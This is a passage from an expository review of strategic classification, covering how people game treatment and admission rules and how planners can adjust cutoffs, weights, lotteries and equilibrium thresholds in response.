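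Competition makes people work harder. Applicants just above a cutoff work hard enough that those just below can't gain by overtaking them. This effort is a burden on applicants, but the places go to the same people as before.

The argument also holds in Sahoo and Wager's model if everyone has the same cost coefficients. People near the threshold then raise their scores more than people far from it, but nobody overtakes anyone else, because whoever starts ahead needs a smaller increase to reach any given score. A capacity-constrained rule learned from a trial would choose the same people at deployment, apart from chance differences. Björkegren and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for predictions: when costs are equal, everybody shifts a behaviour by the same amount, so the planner needs to change only the constant in the formula.

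Sahoo and Wager consider equal costs a very strong assumption. In college admissions, for instance, richer students may find it easier to raise their test scores because they can pay for tutoring.

Liu and colleagues also consider a favoured group whose members score higher for the same skill and effort. Suppose the two groups are the same size, skill is spread evenly from 0 to 1 in each, and the disadvantaged group's scores are 20 per cent lower at equal skill and effort. If the school admits a fifth of all applicants, a favoured applicant has to be above the 71st percentile of skill and a disadvantaged one above the 89th. Strategic response doesn't cause this gap, because the disadvantage applies at every level of effort and so affects scores before people respond. A planner could therefore look for it in trial data. If the favoured group's only advantage were that it could change a covariate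 more easily, that advantage would not show up in the scores people had before responding.

Even when effort is equally hard for everyone, a rule that uses several covariates can misrank people, because the same effort can raise their scores by different amounts. Liu and colleagues' preliminary results for several skills assume that an hour of study is equally hard whichever skill it goes to, and that it adds to the score in proportion to the applicant's level in that skill. Applicants put all their effort into the skill with the highest product of weight and skill level, and the final ranking follows that product. Suppose two skills have equal weights, and an all-rounder has skills of 6 and 6 while a specialist has 9 and 2. The all-rounder's weighted average is higher, at 6 against 5.5. But an hour of study adds 4.5 points to the specialist's score and only 3 to the all-rounder's, so the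 specialist finishes ahead.

### A simulation with "naturals" and "gamers"

Sahoo and Wager simulate a population in which the rule learned from the trial fails for the same reason as the take-home test. Half the people are "naturals" and half are "gamers", and each person has two covariates. The treatment effect equals the first raw covariate, and the planner can treat 30 per cent of the population.

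| | Naturals | Gamers |
|---|---|---|
| Both raw covariates | 5 to 7 | 3 to 5 |
| Cost coefficient, first covariate | 10 to 20 | 0.01 to 0.02 |
| Cost coefficient, second covariate | 10 to 20 | 10 to 20 |

Changing the first covariate takes gamers about a thousandth of the effort it takes naturals. The second covariate is hard for everyone to change. It has no effect of its own on the outcome, but naturals have higher values of it, so it helps to identify them.

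The trial-learned rule puts all its weight on the first covariate. Once people respond, naturals make up 35 per cent of those who pass, although they are half the population. The best rule puts weights of 0.345 on the first covariate and 0.938 on the second, and naturals then make up 69 per cent of those who pass.

These figures follow closely from the formula for the score rise. Random variation in scores has a standard deviation of 3.3, so an extra point adds at most 0.12 to anyone's chance of passing. With a weight of 1 and a cost coefficient of 0.015, a typical gamer's score rises by about 4 points, from 4 to 8, and overtakes the naturals, who stay at about 6. Reducing the weight to 0.345 lowers w² from 1 to 0.12. Gamers then gain about a third of a point, too little to close the naturals' initial lead of roughly 2.6 points on the combined score.

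The average effect is about 6 for naturals and 4 for gamers. Treating 30 per cent of the population therefore yields about 1.4 per person under the trial-learned rule and 1.6 under the best rule, compared with 1.5 for a lottery. Over ten runs, Sahoo and Wager found that the trial-learned rule fell short of the best rule by 0.19 on average. A method that allowed for people's responses, but not for how those responses move the equilibrium threshold, fell short by 0.04, with a margin of 0.05. A method that allowed for both found the best rule.

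Even the best rule gives nearly a third of the places to gamers, mostly because of random noise. The noise has a standard deviation larger than the two-point difference between the groups' raw covariates. Sahoo and Wager set it that high so that people's responses would change smoothly with the rule, as their equilibrium results require. The size of the loss and the thousandfold difference in costs are specific to this design.

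### When the ability to game is a good sign

The correlation between covariates determines whether the planner has a substitute for a covariate that people can game. A separate correlation, between the treatment effect and the ability to game, determines how much harm the gaming does. In the coaching example, the weaker job-seekers had the helpers. If the stronger ones had them instead, take-home scores would be 9 and 4, and the take-home rule would still have a value of 3.

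Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, give a model that shows how much information a covariate loses. The covariate a person shows is the raw covariate plus a rise in proportion to the person's gaming ability. Let t be the standard deviation of the rises divided by the standard deviation of the raw covariate, and let c be the correlation between the raw covariate and gaming ability. Then

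correlation between shown and raw covariate = (1 + c·t) / √(1 + 2·c·t + t²)

| Correlation of gaming ability with raw covariate | t = 0.5 | t = 1 | t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| −0.5 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

If the treatment effect equals the raw covariate and everything is jointly normal, each entry is also the share of the predicted gain over a lottery that remains after people respond. If the correlation is negative and the rises are large, the covariate can become useless, and beyond that point it ranks people in the wrong order.

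The likely sign of the correlation depends on the setting. Frankel and Kartik suggest that sellers who pay for fake reviews may also put less effort into quality, which would make the correlation negative. They expect it to be positive for school tests, since well-off pupils tend to be better prepared and to get more help studying for the test.

Every entry in the table is below 1, so even a positive correlation only slows the loss of information. The covariate can become more informative than it was in the trial only if gaming ability predicts the treatment effect among people with the same raw covariate. The upgrade example meets this condition because only the advanced users among the non-completers respond.

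A moderate response can make the covariate a better predictor of the effect, even when a stronger response would make it a worse one. Suppose the effect equals the raw covariate plus half the person's gaming ability, and that the raw covariate and gaming ability are uncorrelated and have the same standard deviation. Before anyone responds, the covariate has a correlation of 0.89 with the effect. As people raise their covariates more, the correlation increases to 1 at t = 0.5, where the covariate they show combines raw covariate and gaming ability in the same proportions as the effect does. The correlation then falls back to 0.89 at about t = 1.3, and to 0.80 at t = 2.

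In such cases a planner may want to put more weight on a manipulable covariate. Björkegren and colleagues note that their method for anticipating manipulation tends to do this when the people the planner wants to reach can change the covariate more easily. In Sahoo and Wager's college-admissions simulation, the weights on grades that richer students can raise more easily are mostly positive when the outcome favours those students and negative when it favours poorer ones.

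Prediction error can become large after people respond without sending treatment to the wrong people. In another simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, with three correlated behaviours, ordinary regression has an average squared error of 0.27 on the original data and 3,961 after people respond. But people with high values of the main predictor also find manipulation ten times easier. By the model's formula, their predicted outcomes rise by about 93 points, and everyone else's by about 9. The predictions are far too high, yet almost nobody would change places in a ranking, because the largest rises go to people who were already ahead.

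### Dropping covariates that people can manipulate

A common way to guard against gaming is to leave out the covariates that people can easily change. Björkegren and colleagues describe this as assuming that people can change the omitted covariates freely and the remaining ones not at all, whereas most covariates can be changed with some effort or expense.

In the coaching example, dropping the take-home test does no harm. Dropping the first covariate in the naturals and gamers simulation would do little harm. By the same arithmetic as before, a planner using only the second covariate would give about 67 per cent of the places to naturals, compared with 69 per cent under the best rule. The best rule keeps some weight on the first covariate because chance affects both, and two imprecise measures separate the groups better than one. After everyone has responded, the naturals lead the gamers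 by 2.2 points with both covariates and by 2.0 with the second alone.

How much the planner loses depends on how good the substitute is. Suppose again that the effect equals the first raw covariate, that gaming ability is unrelated to it, and that the rises are as spread out as the raw covariate (t = 1). Nobody can change the second covariate. The table shows what share of the full-information gain over a lottery each approach achieves.

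| Correlation of substitute with effect | Manipulable covariate only | Substitute only | Both, with the best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 0.6 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.72 |

Dropping the manipulable covariate gives up 2 points out of 92 when the substitute's correlation with the effect is 0.9, and more than half of what the planner could achieve when it is 0.3. The last column assumes that people respond to a mixed rule as strongly as they do to one that puts all its weight on the manipulable covariate. They would have less reason to, so keeping both covariates would do somewhat better than the table shows.

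Frankel and Kartik's own model has no substitute, because the planner sees only one covariate. The planner wants a decision as close as possible to the covariate's raw value, and the loss is the squared distance between them. Ignoring the covariate can do better than the naive rule, which treats the observed value as the raw one. If gaming ability is unrelated to the raw covariate and the average rise is zero, ignoring it does better when the rises under the naive rule are more spread out than the raw covariate. But ignoring it always does worse than a rule that the planner re-estimates until it fits the data people produce in response to it. When the two spreads are equal, the loss is 1 for ignoring the covariate and 0.32 for the re-estimated rule. Committing in advance to a weight on the covariate even lower than the re-estimated rule's reduces the loss further.

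The planner doesn't need to drop a covariate that is easy to change if everyone finds it equally easy, at least when places are limited and the planner ignores the burden on applicants. If everybody could get 3 points of help with the take-home test, the strong job-seekers would score 9 and the weaker ones 7, so the planner could still tell them apart. A covariate that most people find fairly hard to change can do more damage if a few people who would gain little from treatment can change it easily.

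Dropping a covariate also moves its weight onto the others. Suppose people can change two correlated covariates equally easily, and the planner gives each a weight of one half. By the formula for the score rise, a response then adds half as much to the score as it would if one covariate had all the weight, provided a point has the same effect on the chance of passing in both cases. In the coaching example, the strong job-seekers' raw lead would be 2 points either way. The protection from splitting the weight depends on people having to change each covariate separately, so a tutor who raises both scores at once would weaken it.

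## Theory: adjusting the rule when the response is known

A planner who knows how people will respond to a rule can adjust the rule before announcing it. The simplest adjustment is a stricter cutoff, so that the people who qualify by responding are people the treatment would help.

### Moving the cutoff

Bong's correction is for the model with linear effects and quadratic costs, in which a person's reach, ρ, is the most they can raise the CATE that the planner infers. Suppose the planner announces a cutoff at k, and take a person whose true CATE, τ, is below it:

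1. In the steepest direction, each unit of distance raises the implied CATE by B, so the shortest way to the line has length (k − τ)/B.
2. Moving a distance d costs λd²/2, so getting to the line costs λ(k − τ)²/(2B²).
3. The person moves if this is no more than v, the private value of treatment. That is the case when k − τ is at most B · √(2v/λ), which is the reach ρ.

A cutoff announced at k therefore treats everyone whose true CATE is at least k − ρ. The planner wants this threshold to be zero, so the right cutoff to announce is k = ρ. If everyone has the same costs, this shift produces the ideal allocation, with no harmful treatment and no missed benefit.

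In the coaching example with effects spread evenly from −3 to +3 months, suppose everyone can raise their score by up to one month. A cutoff at zero loses 0.08 months per job-seeker. Moving the cutoff to one month eliminates this loss, because everyone with a true effect between 0 and 1 raises their score to the cutoff and nobody with a negative effect can reach it.

The corrected rule relies on gaming. As before, 17 per cent of job-seekers game the rule and they spend as much doing so, but they are now people who benefit from coaching. On average they spend a third of what a place is worth to them, and someone who would barely benefit spends nearly the place's full value to them.

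People whom treatment would help slightly must also know that they need to respond, and be willing to. Suppose half the job-seekers never respond, perhaps because they think it dishonest. With a cutoff of zero, some of the other half get treatment that harms them, which loses 0.04 months per job-seeker. A cutoff of one month prevents this harm, but some of those who don't respond miss treatment that would help them, which also loses 0.04 months per job-seeker. The best single cutoff is half a month, which loses 0.02 months per job-seeker.

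### One cutoff for groups with different costs

People who never respond are an extreme case of a group that finds manipulation difficult or expensive. When groups differ in how far they can shift their measured characteristics, no single cutoff is right for all of them, and the best compromise depends on the planner's objective.

Suppose 80 per cent of job-seekers have a reach of 2 months because they live in the city, where tutors sell exam tricks. The other 20 per cent live in the countryside and have a reach of half a month. Treatment effects are spread evenly from −3 to +3 months in both groups. Losses in the table are in months of work per person, relative to treating exactly those who benefit.

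| Planner's aim | Announced cutoff | Lowest true effect treated, city | Lowest true effect treated, rural | Loss, city | Loss, rural | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0 | −2 | −0.5 | 0.333 | 0.021 | 0.271 |
| Highest average outcome | 1.7 | −0.3 | 1.2 | 0.008 | 0.120 | 0.030 |
| No harmful treatment | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.188 | 0.038 |
| Smallest loss for the worst-off group | 1.25 | −0.75 | 0.75 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.047 |
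| A separate cutoff for each group | 2 and 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A planner who maximises the average outcome raises the cutoff until the next small increase would do as much harm as good. Each increase excludes some city people whom coaching would set back and some rural people whom it would help. When effects are equally dense around the line in every group, as here, the harm and good balance at the average reach, weighted by group size (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.7). With other distributions, Bong gives only a necessary condition, so the planner has to compare candidate cutoffs.

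To avoid all harmful treatment, the planner must set the cutoff by the group with the longest reach, however small that group is. This disadvantages the rural job-seekers, who then need a true benefit of 1.5 months to get a place.

Bong measures how well off a group is by its shortfall from its own ideal allocation, so the worst-off group needn't be the poorest. By this measure, the city job-seekers are worst off under the uncorrected rule. The cutoff of 1.7 removes most of their loss but makes the rural loss nearly six times as large. The average loss falls from 0.271 to 0.030, so a planner who reported only the average would miss the increase in the rural loss.

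### Bong's simulations

Bong tests these cutoffs in the simulation in which the uncorrected rule treated 87 per cent of people. The three groups make up 60, 25 and 15 per cent of the population and have reaches of 0.90, 0.70 and 0.35. In each of 200 replications, the planner knows the manipulation costs but estimates the CATEs from 6,000 people. These data are observational, so the estimates have to adjust for the covariates that influence who gets treated. Bong then applies each rule to 50,000 new people who respond to it. The ideal allocation would gain about 0.298 per person over treating nobody.

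| Rule | Average cutoff | Total loss | From harmful treatment | From missed benefit | Loss in worst-off group | Share treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0 | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.000 | 0.168 | 87% |
| Highest average outcome | 0.773 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.044 | 52% |
| No harmful treatment | 0.901 | 0.014 | 0.000 | 0.014 | 0.073 | 45% |
| Smallest worst-group loss | 0.625 | 0.020 | 0.017 | 0.002 | 0.027 | 60% |
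| Separate cutoffs | – | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.003 | 53% |

Each of the single corrected cutoffs removes at least 85 per cent of the loss, so in this population correcting the cutoff matters far more than choosing between the aims. But the simulated people behave exactly as the correction assumes, including having quadratic costs. The simulation therefore shows that errors in estimating CATEs do little damage, but it cannot show whether real applicants have quadratic costs.

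In a separate simulation, the planner doesn't know people's reach and has to infer it from how 1,200 of them respond to a known rule. Someone who started 0.6 below the line and got in must have a reach of at least 0.6, and someone who started 0.8 below and failed must have a reach of less than 0.8. With enough such cases, the planner can narrow the reach to a small interval. Using the interval's midpoint reduces the loss from 0.1278 to 0.0118. Using its upper end instead cuts harmful treatment from 0.0036 to 0.00036 but misses more benefit, so the total loss rises to 0.0159. Some harm remains because the planner still gets the sign of a few CATEs wrong.

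The inference works this well only if people respond without error and value treatment equally. When Bong adds noise to the responses or lets people value treatment differently, some people succeed from further away than others who fail, and no single reach fits the data. The estimate is also valid only for the rule that produced it. If a new rule gives twice as much credit for each test point, each point gained takes people twice as far, and the reach doubles.

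### Separate cutoffs for separate groups

Separate cutoffs do best in both the worked example and the simulation. But Bong notes that institutions or laws may restrict them, and that using them inappropriately could worsen exclusion or unfairness.

Say the cutoff is 2 months in the city and half a month in the countryside. If two applicants honestly report the same true effect of 1.5 months, only the rural one gets a place. The city applicant has to game the rule to get one. Bong's model has no applicants who can't do this, because it assumes that everyone in a group has the same costs of gaming. In a real city, some people can't afford a tutor, and the higher cutoff shuts them out because their neighbours can game the rule.

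The case for separate cutoffs is that a common one also treats the groups differently. At a common cutoff of 2 months, city applicants get in if coaching helps them at all, while rural applicants need a benefit of at least 1.5 months. Which arrangement is fairer depends largely on how much costs vary within each group. If they vary nearly as much as they do between groups, separate cutoffs mostly replace one kind of unfairness with another. Separate cutoffs also require the planner to verify each applicant's group. Bong assumes that people can't change their group, but a city job-seeker might give a cousin's rural address.

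### Giving manipulable covariates less weight

Besides moving the cutoff, a planner can change the score itself by giving less weight to covariates that some people can manipulate more than others.

In Frankel and Kartik's model, the planner wants a graded decision, such as how much credit to offer, to match a person's raw covariate, η. If the rule puts weight w on the covariate, the person shows η + wγ, where γ is gaming ability. Suppose η and γ are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1. After the planner adjusts the constant so that decisions are right on average, the error for each person, measured from the averages of η and γ, is

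w(η + wγ) − η = w²γ − (1 − w)η

and the average squared error is (1 − w)² + w⁴. The first part is the error from making too little use of the covariate. The second comes from gaming, and it rises steeply because a larger weight makes people respond more and also makes the response count for more.

| How the planner chooses the weight | Weight | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the covariate | 0 | 1 |
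| Uses data from before anyone responded | 1 | 1 |
| Re-estimates until the rule fits the data it produces | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Minimises the error, allowing for the response | 0.59 | 0.29 |

The best weight is lower than 0.68, the weight that fits the data. Because 0.68 makes the best use of the covariate as people now show it, a small move away from it does almost no harm. Lowering the weight by 0.01 adds about 0.0004 to the error through worse use of the data. But people also game less when the weight is lower, which makes the data more accurate and reduces the error by about 0.0064.

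If everyone has the same gaming ability, the planner has no reason to underweight any covariate. Ball (2019), in *Scoring Strategic Agents*, extends the model to several covariates and shows that in this case the planner can subtract the common response without losing information. Bong's cutoff shift does the same for a treatment rule.

Underweighting can also be a mistake if gaming ability is part of what the planner wants, as when a college values the skills that help applicants prepare for a test. In the example above, Frankel and Kartik's formula implies that the best weight is higher than the re-estimated one once gaming ability makes up more than 38 per cent of what the planner wants to match. These results cover only rules that are linear in the covariates. Ball finds that a non-linear rule can sometimes do better, though only in a construction that he considers unrealistic.

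### Why the planner has to commit

Once people have responded to a weight of 0.59, their data are fairly accurate, and the weight that fits those data best is 0.74. Switching to it would cut the error from 0.29 to 0.26. But if people expect the switch, they will game more from the start, and the planner ends up back at 0.68. The weight of 0.59 therefore helps only if people believe the planner will stick to it.

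A single large planner, such as a dominant search engine, might be able to make less than full use of its data. Frankel and Kartik argue that competing planners can't, because a bank that underuses credit data, for example, puts itself at a disadvantage to its rivals.

Ball shows that an intermediary can supply part of the missing commitment. A credit-scoring firm sees the covariates and passes only a score to the lender. The lender can't put weight back onto a covariate it never sees, so the firm can underweight the covariates for which people differ most in how easily they can change them. The firm has to overweight others to keep the score correct on average, because otherwise the lender would adjust for the error.

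The table shows one of Ball's examples, in which two covariates predict a borrower's quality equally well, but the ability to manipulate covariate B varies twice as much as the ability to manipulate covariate A. Quality has a variance of 1.

| Rule | Weight on A | Weight on B | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores responses | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.395 |
| Lender sees the covariates and re-estimates | 0.338 | 0.285 | 0.377 |
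| Lender sees only the best score | 0.350 | 0.273 | 0.376 |
| Lender commits to a rule | 0.332 | 0.262 | 0.375 |

Here, as in the example with one covariate, nearly all of the improvement comes from re-estimating the rule on data that people produce in response to it, which requires no commitment. Commitment can help much more when people with low raw values are the best at gaming. In an extreme case that Frankel and Kartik describe, the re-estimated rule does almost no better than ignoring the covariate, while the best rule makes almost no errors.

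Cutoff corrections may also need commitment, though not when costs are equal. In that case, once people have responded to Bong's cutoff, everyone at or above it benefits from treatment and everyone below it would be harmed, so the planner has no reason to change it. But with a common cutoff of 1.7 in the city and rural example, rural job-seekers with true effects between 0 and 1.2 months stay below the cutoff and report honestly. Nobody from the city shows a score in that range, so the planner can see that these job-seekers would benefit but has to refuse them to keep to the cutoff.

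### From prediction to treatment

Frankel and Kartik study prediction, as does Ball, and Munro warns that such results don't carry over directly to treatment effects. If a shop sent coupons to the customers it predicted were most likely to buy with one, it would choose the sure buyers, on whom it loses money, over the reluctant ones, who buy with probability 0.75.

The planner could avoid this by predicting each person's treatment effect. But the predictor with the lowest squared error needn't give the best rule, because squared error penalises every misjudged effect, while a rule goes wrong only when a misjudged effect leads to the wrong treatment decision.

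When a rule uses one covariate and a cutoff, lowering the covariate's weight and scaling down the cutoff to match doesn't change the rule. Treating everyone whose score is at least 10 is the same as treating everyone for whom half the score is at least 5, so people have the same incentive to change their score. With several covariates, the relative weights matter, which is why shifting weight to the covariate that nobody could easily change helped in Sahoo and Wager's simulation of naturals and gamers.

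With a single covariate, the equivalent of lowering its weight is to make the treatment probability rise gradually instead of jumping from 0 to 1. In Munro's continuous version of the coupon example, the shop earns $5.55 per customer under the best gradual rule and $5.49 under the steep rule, so the gradual rule recovers about a quarter of what the shop lost to gaming.

### Giving out the coupon by lottery

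When the covariate has only two values, the rule can't rise gradually, but the planner can still lower the treatment probability in the favoured group. Suppose the shop gives each customer who leaves an item in the cart a coupon with probability p, and gives none to the rest. Its profit per customer has three parts:

1. With no coupons, the shop earns $5.
2. Reluctant buyers are half of all customers, and a coupon earns the shop $3.75 on each. They add 0.5 × 3.75 × p = 1.875p.
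3. Waiting is worth 5p dollars to a sure buyer. Waiting costs run evenly from $0 to $10, so a fraction p/2 of sure buyers wait, which is p/4 of all customers. Each of them gets a coupon with probability p and then costs the shop $5. This subtracts 5 × p/4 × p = 1.25p².

profit = 5 + 1.875p − 1.25p²

The loss on sure buyers depends on p squared because, when the coupon probability p is lower, fewer of them wait and fewer of those who wait get a coupon. The slope of the profit is 1.875 − 2.5p, so profit peaks at p = 0.75, where the shop earns $5.703, compared with $5.625 when coupons are certain.

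The lottery therefore recovers only $0.078 of the $1.25 that the shop lost to gaming, or about 6 per cent. It saves $0.547 on sure buyers but gives up $0.469 on reluctant buyers who go without a coupon. Customers lose much more than the shop gains. Their average benefit, after subtracting the nuisance of waiting, falls from $2.50 to about $1.76. (Munro's table has $1.875, but the calculation that produces its other entries gives $1.76.)

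A lottery is worth more when gaming is heavier. If waiting costs ranged only up to $5, every sure buyer would wait for a guaranteed coupon, and the shop would earn $4.375, less than with no coupons. The best coupon probability would be 37.5 per cent, and the shop would earn $5.35.

The shop also has to keep to p = 0.75 after customers have decided whether to wait. At that point, the coupon still has a positive average effect of $1.36 among customers who leave items, so the shop could earn another $0.23 per customer by giving all of them one. But if customers expect this, they will wait as though the coupon were certain, and profit will return to $5.625.

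The timing of the draw also matters. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) distinguishes random rules whose outcome people learn before they respond from those whose outcome they don't know when they respond. Suppose the shop drew lots each morning and announced either that everyone who left an item that day would get a coupon or that nobody would. Sure buyers would wait only on coupon days. With coupons on three days out of four, the average profit would be 0.75 × 5.625 + 0.25 × 5 = $5.47, less than with no lottery.

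Allowing the planner to randomise can't make the best rule worse, since the planner can still choose a fixed rule. Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, show this for rules that classify people, and give conditions under which drawing a rule at random for each person is strictly more accurate than using the best fixed rule. One is that the best fixed rule still makes errors. The other is that two fixed rules tie for best and no single response can game both. For example, an employment agency with two such tests might have each applicant take both, then toss a coin to decide which one counts. Applicants would have to pay for help with both tests or risk paying for help with the wrong one.

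### Why a stricter cutoff doesn't repair the coupon rule

Bong's correction recovers everything when costs are equal, whereas the best coupon lottery recovers very little. The main reason is how the cost of qualifying varies between people. In Bong's model, people with lower true effects have to move further to qualify, so a strict enough cutoff is worth meeting for everyone who benefits and for no one else. Among the sure buyers, the cost of waiting is unrelated to the coupon's effect. The shop loses $5 on each of them whether waiting costs them 10 cents or $4.

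The shop also can't announce a stricter cutoff, because a customer either leaves an item in the cart or doesn't. The only other all-or-nothing rules are to give coupons to everybody, to nobody, or to those who check out at once, and each does worse.

If the shop recorded how long an item stayed in the cart, it could require a longer wait. Suppose that doubling the required time doubled every sure buyer's cost of waiting and that reluctant buyers stayed away that long anyway. Only a quarter of sure buyers would then wait, and profit would rise to $6.25, recovering half of the loss without a lottery. So before turning to lotteries, a planner should check whether a more detailed covariate would separate the people who benefit from those who don't. The gain in this example depends on reluctant buyers being willing to wait. In Munro's continuous version they never change their behaviour, so a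 stricter cutoff would exclude some of them too.

### Objections to lotteries

A lottery treats people with identical records differently. At p = 0.75, a quarter of the reluctant buyers get no coupon, even though the shop would profit from giving them one. This hardly matters for coupons, but a clinic that used the same method would refuse treatment to some patients it expected to help, to discourage others from posing as patients. Geary and Gouk acknowledge that existing regulations may limit the use of randomised rules.

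One defence of randomising is that everyone who shows the same covariates has the same chance, while a deterministic rule gives places to people who are able to game it. This defence is strongest when places are limited, because the planner then has to refuse some people who would benefit under any rule. Li and Qiu (2026), in *Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation*, study a planner with a fixed number of places who cares about applicants' wasted effort as well as about choosing the most deserving. They find that when places grow in proportion to applicants, the planner should randomise among people near the cutoff. These people then have little reason to inflate their records, because doing so barely changes their chances, and people slightly above them don't have to work as hard to stay ahead. Randomising barely worsens the selection, because applicants near the cutoff are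 almost equally deserving. They also cite evidence from Turkey that randomly assigning college seats to lower-scoring students reduces stress for students overall.

This argument doesn't extend to the coupon lottery. In Li and Qiu's model, everyone can inflate their record with the same effort, so a strict ranking could already choose the right people, and their lottery serves to spare applicants effort. The shop has no shortage of coupons, but it withholds them from customers who would use them well, which leaves its customers worse off on balance. A planner in the shop's position needs to show that gaming is heavy enough to justify refusing those people, and in the coupon example the gain is 8 cents.

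## Simulation: applicants competing for a limited number of places

A planner who uses Bong's correction announces a cutoff and treats everyone who reaches it, no matter how many do. A college with a fixed number of places can't do this. It can choose how much weight to give test scores and grades, but the score an applicant needs depends on how everyone else scores. Each applicant who raises their score therefore makes it slightly harder for the others to get in.

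When everyone responds equally, the threshold rises with the scores, as in the model of Korean school competition in *The Race for Elite Destinations* (2026). Selective US colleges became harder to enter in a similar way. *Playing the Admissions Game* (Bound, Hershbein and Long, 2009) reports that the 75th percentile maths score of accepted students rose steadily between 1986 and 2003 at the top 20 public universities, private colleges and liberal arts colleges. It finds limited evidence on whether the competition improved learning in the long term, and that evidence suggests little benefit.

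A study of Chilean schools illustrates how large the effect through the cutoff can be. Chile assigns pupils to public schools through a central system, and the government gives some families information about school quality. *Causal Inference under Interference through Designed Markets* (Munro, 2025) compares families who reported receiving this information with similar families who didn't. The comparison suggests that the information raises low-income families' access to good schools by nearly 1.5 percentage points. But informed families compete for the same places at good schools. After allowing for this, Munro estimates that informing everyone would raise access by only 0.5 points, while informing a well-chosen subset of families would raise it by 1.8.

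### How the threshold settles

Sahoo and Wager, whose paper appeared in the journal *Operations Research* in 2025, model a college that keeps the same weights year after year. The score is again a weighted sum of covariates, with the scale fixed so that the squares of the weights add up to 1. Each year proceeds as follows:

1. New applicants learn the weights and last year's threshold, which is the score that separated accepted from rejected applicants.
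2. They change their covariates as far as is worthwhile, and chance raises or lowers each one.
3. The college ranks the applicants and fills its places from the top, which sets a new threshold.
4. The following year's applicants respond to the new threshold.

The threshold is in equilibrium at s if the college still needs a threshold of s to fill its places after applicants have responded to it.

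In one of Sahoo and Wager's illustrations, an applicant has a raw score of 3, and raising it by d points takes effort worth 0.1 × d² of the value of a place. Suppose that all applicants are like this, that the college has places for half of them, and that chance moves scores by a standard deviation of 1.6 points. If last year's threshold was 3, applicants raise their scores by about 1 point, and the new threshold is 4.0. The threshold then rises to 4.2 and stays there. By that point, everyone has raised their score by about 1.25 points, through effort worth 16 per cent of the value of a place, and still has a one-in-two chance of getting in.

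Sahoo and Wager judge a set of weights by its value at the equilibrium threshold because a college may be unable to revise its weights every year. With a finite number of applicants, the threshold never settles completely, since each year's group is different. The more applicants there are, the closer the threshold stays to the equilibrium.

### Why the model needs noise

If chance has only a small effect on scores, the threshold may never settle. In a simulation with the same identical applicants, but with chance moving their scores by a standard deviation of only 0.3, applicants aim a little above last year's threshold to guard against bad luck. Because they all do this, the threshold rises every year, from 3.0 to 3.6, 4.2, 4.7, 5.1, 5.6 and 5.9. Reaching it then takes more effort than a place is worth, so everyone gives up at once, the threshold falls back to 3.0 and the cycle begins again.

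More noise prevents this because extra effort then raises the chance of admission gradually. Applicants respond to a higher threshold by adjusting their effort a little instead of switching between a large effort and none. Sahoo and Wager prove how much noise is enough. When changing a covariate by d costs g · d², and g is the lowest such coefficient for any applicant and covariate, their conditions become:

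- If the variance of the noise is above 0.121/g, each set of weights has exactly one equilibrium threshold.
- If the variance is above 0.242/g, the threshold also converges to that equilibrium from any starting point.

With g = 0.1, these conditions require noise with standard deviations of at least 1.10 and 1.56 points. A system with less noise may still settle, but the theory does not guarantee it.

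The required noise increases as gaming gets easier. If the easiest covariate to change became a hundred times easier, the standard deviation of the noise would have to be ten times larger. The guarantee is therefore hardest to satisfy when applicants can game the rule with little effort, such as by misreporting something.

According to Sahoo and Wager, the source of the noise matters little as long as it makes people respond smoothly. Applicants might misunderstand the rule, or the college might randomise some of its decisions. Randomising also changes who gets in, as Liu and colleagues show for a school that draws lots among all applicants above a lower cutoff. In the earlier example, one group's scores are 20 per cent lower at equal skill and effort. Drawing lots among the top two-fifths instead of admitting the top fifth raises that group's admission rate from 11 to 17 per cent, but the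 school gets a lower-scoring class.

### Two effects of changing a weight

When the college changes a weight, the average outcome changes in two ways. The direct effect is the change that would occur if the threshold stayed fixed, including both the new scoring of applicants and their response to the new weights. The second effect comes from moving the threshold until the number of accepted applicants again equals the number of places.

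Let V(w, s, r) be the average outcome when the college uses weights w, applicants respond to a threshold of s, and the college applies a threshold of r. At equilibrium, s and r are equal, and

total effect of changing w = ∂V/∂w + (∂V/∂s + ∂V/∂r) · ds/dw

The first term is the direct effect, which Sahoo and Wager call the model gradient. The rest is the equilibrium gradient, which is the change in outcomes per one-point change in the threshold, multiplied by the number of points the threshold moves.

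In an invented example, the outcome is the number of months a student stays enrolled, counting zero for anyone the college rejects. Suppose a slightly higher weight on maths grades would bring an extra 2 per cent of applicants above the old threshold, and they would stay for 12 months on average. The direct effect is a gain of 0.02 × 12 = 0.24 months per applicant. But the college has no extra places, so the threshold rises until 2 per cent of applicants lose their places. If those applicants would have stayed for 14 months on average, the loss is 0.02 × 14 = 0.28 months per applicant. The total effect is −0.04 months per applicant, so the college should lower the weight, even though the direct effect alone favours raising it.

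If all students would stay equally long, no choice of weights could change the average outcome, because the number of students admitted is fixed. The direct effect could still be large, but the effect through the threshold would cancel it exactly. In the college-admissions simulation, Sahoo and Wager find that the two effects often have opposite signs, so the total is much smaller than either. A planner who estimated only the direct effect could move the weights a long way in the wrong direction.

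### Estimating both effects with small random changes

The method for estimating these effects comes from *Experimenting in Equilibrium* (Wager and Xu, 2019), which studies a platform deciding how much to pay its suppliers, such as drivers. In an ordinary experiment, the platform might raise pay for a random half of its drivers. More of them would then work, leaving fewer customers for the other half, so the comparison would mix the effect of pay with the effect of extra competition. Wager and Xu instead raise pay very slightly for some drivers and lower it by the same amount for others, so the total supply of drivers hardly changes. Comparing the two groups shows how drivers respond to pay when competition stays the same. They then use a model of the market to estimate the effect of changing everyone's pay.

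Sahoo and Wager adapt the method to a college in these steps:

1. The college uses one set of weights until the threshold settles.
2. For each applicant and each weight, it tosses a coin and raises or lowers the weight by a small amount, 0.025 in the simulations. It tells applicants the weights that will apply to them.
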